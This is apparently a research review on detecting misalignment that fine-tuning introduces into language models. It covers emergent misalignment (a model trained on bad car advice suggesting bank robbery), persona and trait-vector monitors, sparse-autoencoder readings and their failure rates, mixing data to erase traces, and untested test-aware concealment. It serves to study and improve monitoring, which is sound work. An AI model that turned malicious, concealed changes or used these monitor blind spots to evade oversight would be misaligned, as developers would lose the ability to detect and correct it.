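In a test that needs less compute, the developer could take the old version's recorded activations on the probe set and add the drug dose feature's decoder direction at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the flour tokens. This would be a good check on refitted and joint dictionaries because the developer would know exactly what changed. It would not show whether real training produces changes of this kind. Nobody appears to have tried either test on the meaning of a single feature.

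Planted changes can also be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. The method averages the difference between the old and new activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For one cake model, the average difference translated to "Culinary" and "masterful". An AI agent given this information identified the broad purpose of a fine-tune more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

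Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended lesson less well. A developer should therefore mix the recipe answers with normal customer conversations and check that the chatbot still learned to give the odd warnings. The matched series also helps. Both series are about cooking, so a monitor that detects only the subject will flag both.

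### Features that rise with the share of bad data

In 2024, an early experiment on three small chat models compared the most active features before and after fine-tuning. The two sets overlapped less on text about the fine-tune's subject than on general text, which suggested that features related to the subject change more than others. That is plausible, but the overlap would also be lower if the subject text activated more features near the cutoff for counting as most active.

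Later work suggests that "related to the target" is too narrow. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject. Models trained this way can give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

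Wang and colleagues compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. The feature with the tenth-largest increase activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm. A developer who monitored only features about cars would not have seen any of these changes.

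*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75 per cent for computer code. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. They caution that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that elicited it.

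This is the closest existing experiment to sense injection for a feature, but the planted change is different. The feature probably still represents the same sort of character, and the model now uses it when answering ordinary questions. In the terms used for words, its use has changed more than its meaning. The experiment shows that a feature can reveal a change in the model, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can detect an outdated label.

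A series of planted changes can also expose problems with a monitor that looks perfect. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) mixed harmful medical advice into fine-tuning data at rates from 1 to 20 per cent. Its monitor passes the change in activations through a frozen dictionary, removes features associated with style, and measures the size of what remains. On a small Qwen model, it separated contaminated from clean fine-tunes with an AUC of 1.000 at every rate. Fine-tunes on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

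However, the score hardly depended on how much harmful data there was. The gap between contaminated and clean scores, divided by their spread, was 3.28 at 1 per cent and 3.67 at 20 per cent. In Parekh's formula for the detection limit, the gap grows in proportion to the contamination, so the ratio would be about 66 at 20 per cent if the spread stayed the same. Either the effect is almost complete at 1 per cent, or the score reflects some other difference between the two groups of fine-tunes. More clean runs, matched in subject and settings, would help distinguish these explanations.

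### From thousands of features to a few traits

A developer who mainly worries about a few kinds of misbehaviour could track those directly. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as evil, and then to display its opposite. A second model grades the responses, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of responses:

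$$v=\bar{h}^{+}-\bar{h}^{-}$$

To monitor fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues measure how far the model's activations move along a persona vector $v$. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they showed that persona vectors predict, and can be used to control, the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

This approach needs no feature dictionary, so the developer has nothing to refit or match, and testing a handful of traits requires little correction for multiple comparisons. But it can find only the changes the developer thought to look for. For example, a vector for evil would probably not reveal that the drug dose feature had also begun to activate on flour.

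A trait direction can also become outdated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait directions at 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B and found usable ones within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet adding them to the finished chat model still changed its behaviour in the expected way. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that an old direction matches the current one. After long training, it would be safer to extract the direction again and compare it with the old one.

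*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, extends the idea to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gives 150 activations on each side, all taken at the last token before the model answers. The trait direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two sides' average activations, scaled to length 1.

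At each checkpoint $k$, they run the same 115 neutral prompts and average the activations. The prompts include technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions, plus 15 that put pressure on the model, such as by telling it to just agree. The drift along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar{h}^{(k)}-\bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. Averaging first does no harm here, unlike with a sparse autoencoder, because the dot product of an average is the average of the dot products.

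### How well seven traits predicted misbehaviour

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four datasets to calibrate the monitor: insecure code, mostly harmless requests mixed with some harmful ones, bad medical advice, and ordinary mathematics problems. They kept three others for testing: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation. Three runs per model and dataset, with 13 checkpoints each, gave 624 checkpoints for calibration and 468 for testing.

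Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. A checkpoint was labelled dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its gradable answers were misaligned. For each model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) learned to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven drift values.

The table compares this monitor with alternatives that use other inputs. Most of these appear in the configuration that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints:

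| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven traits together missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent). Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent, so the content of the traits mattered. However, honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent, so the trait names need cautious interpretation, and the seven numbers are not separate measurements of character.

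The comparison with the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about feature dictionaries in general. This one had 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in Wang and colleagues' dictionary, and took a few seconds to train. It also took averaged activations as input, which has the drawback described earlier. A fair comparison would use a large dictionary, encode every token, and select features on the calibration data.

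In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, fine-tuning on the safe answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as fine-tuning on the reckless ones, so distance alone would have been a poor guide to misalignment. The monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21 per cent as high for the safe fine-tune as for the reckless one. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

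The main test was easier than "held-out" suggests. The only test datasets that made models dangerous were financial advice and misinformation, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When the researchers calibrated without the medical data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. When they calibrated on reckless sports advice instead of any professional advice, it missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous professional-advice checkpoints. Removing the sports data as well raised this to 68 per cent. The monitor seems to need some strongly harmful examples, though not necessarily on the same subject.

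The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the run crossed the behavioural threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its advantage is that reading activations takes much less compute than generating and grading answers.

The calibration did not always carry over to other settings. The monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints after full fine-tuning. In a larger Qwen model it missed all of them, although recalibration reduced this to 16 per cent. It never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this.

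### When reasoning masks a change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested behaviour and internal readings on the same planted changes in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off.

Kaplan's main behavioural test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more resources or access than its task needs. Each question has six wordings. Another 30 questions, also in six wordings each, are about human oversight, and 35 harmful requests have one wording each. A separate language model classifies the answers as aligned or not.

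Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version of a model answered every question twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly on self-interest for 2 of 40 versions, on oversight for 1, and on harmful requests for none. Chance alone would produce about 2 in each category at the 5 per cent level, so the test gave no more false positives than expected.

The planted changes came from 6,000 medical questions with correct and subtly harmful answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on mixtures from 0 to 100 per cent harmful, and Llama on 0, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. Each result is relative to the model trained only on correct answers, which controls for the effect of fine-tuning on medical advice. For the internal readings, Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The table gives the power-seeking reading for Qwen as a percentage of its shift at 100 per cent harmful, and the fall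 in aligned answers about self-interest in percentage points:

| Harmful share | Internal reading | Fall with reasoning off | Fall with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, answers from the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, roughly in line with the internal reading. On new medical questions, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful data gave harmful answers 2 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

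Llama has no reasoning phase, and its behaviour and internal readings both shifted strongly. With the 75 per cent harmful mixture, the power-seeking reading had reached 94 per cent of its full shift, while aligned answers had fallen by 18.6 points, about 61 per cent of their final drop. The two measures therefore agree on the direction of change, but three harmful mixtures are too few to show that they change at the same rate.

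In a separate experiment on the 75 per cent model, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall in aligned answers from 20.9 to 4.7 points. Filling that space with repeated dots also seemed to help somewhat, though that result is less certain. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not reaching harmful conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mostly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect again. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would help test the first explanation.

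### Choosing the standard to test against

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, from the prompt, before the model had written anything. These readings broadly matched the model's behaviour with reasoning off, but differed from the answers it gave after reasoning. This difference does not show that the readings were right and the behaviour was misleading. Readings taken at the end of the reasoning might have matched those answers, but Kaplan did not take any.

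The setting used for testing affects any monitor that learns from behaviour. If the 75 per cent Qwen model were one of the test cases, an alarm on it would count as false with reasoning on and correct with reasoning off. Calibrating only on answers with reasoning could make a monitor miss most of the shift. A developer should test each checkpoint under every setting that customers might use, and label it dangerous if it fails under any of them.

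A behavioural score of zero also depends on how many questions the developer asked. Parekh reports that contamination below 7.5 per cent had no detectable effect on the output, but the test used only 30 prompts. Zero harmful answers out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Insensitive behavioural tests may therefore explain some of the apparent lead of internal signals over behaviour.

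The internal readings have a more serious weakness as a standard. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice did not make its behaviour less aligned, but it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. If both movements are in the same direction, a monitor that compares each version with the original would score the harmless fine-tune about two-thirds as high as the entirely harmful one. The readings also varied between training runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed were 16 per cent of the full shift apart, so the reading of 20 per cent at the lowest harmful share in the table is barely above the noise.

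A blind comparison of the passages that activate a feature is a better test of its label than trait readings or behaviour. The drug dose feature could start firing on flour without changing any answer, and its label would still be out of date. An alarm built on the feature should be tested against messages that people have labelled independently, like the test inputs Duan used for activation monitors. Claims about what the model will do should be tested against its behaviour. If the developer also claims that a feature causes the behaviour, the test should include an intervention like those Galichin and colleagues used for refusal.

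None of these experiments tested a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test. Two AI judges thought Kaplan's questions looked like tests, although the questions that looked most artificial showed no less drift than the others. Internal readings might help detect deliberate concealment, but the evidence so far comes from models that were not trying to conceal anything.

### The minimum evidence before use

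A developer should have the following evidence before relying on a monitor:

1. **A false-alarm rate for whole fine-tunes.** Checkpoints from one run are too similar to count separately. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor stayed silent on all 12 test runs that remained harmless, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22 per cent per run. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 independent harmless runs without an alarm.
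2. **A response to planted changes.** The score should increase with the share of altered data and stay near the noise floor in the matched harmless series. The developer should repeat several shares with new seeds, and report the smallest share that the monitor catches at least 80 per cent of the time.
3. **A test on an unfamiliar kind of change.** At least one planted change should differ from everything in the calibration data in what it teaches as well as in its subject. For feature labels, the test should include related meanings, which were the harder case for words.
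4. **A comparison with simpler monitors.** A feature dictionary should do better than the distance the activations moved, the training loss and a few trait directions, using the same runs.
5. **A check against the right standard.** The developer should choose the standard before looking at the monitor's scores, test every setting in use, and report how large a change could remain undetected.
6. **A realistic search.** If the monitor scans a whole dictionary, the planted changes should be as rare as real ones are likely to be, since false flags can otherwise seem much less of a problem than they are.
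7. **A list of conditions for retesting.** These should include a new base model, a different fine-tuning method and new probe prompts. When Nghiem and colleagues paraphrased the prompts that define their traits, the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent at the same alarm threshold.

A monitor that falls short of this can still help the developer decide which checkpoints to give a full behavioural test first. The developer should also test a random sample of the checkpoints the monitor did not flag, because otherwise the changes it missed will not be found.
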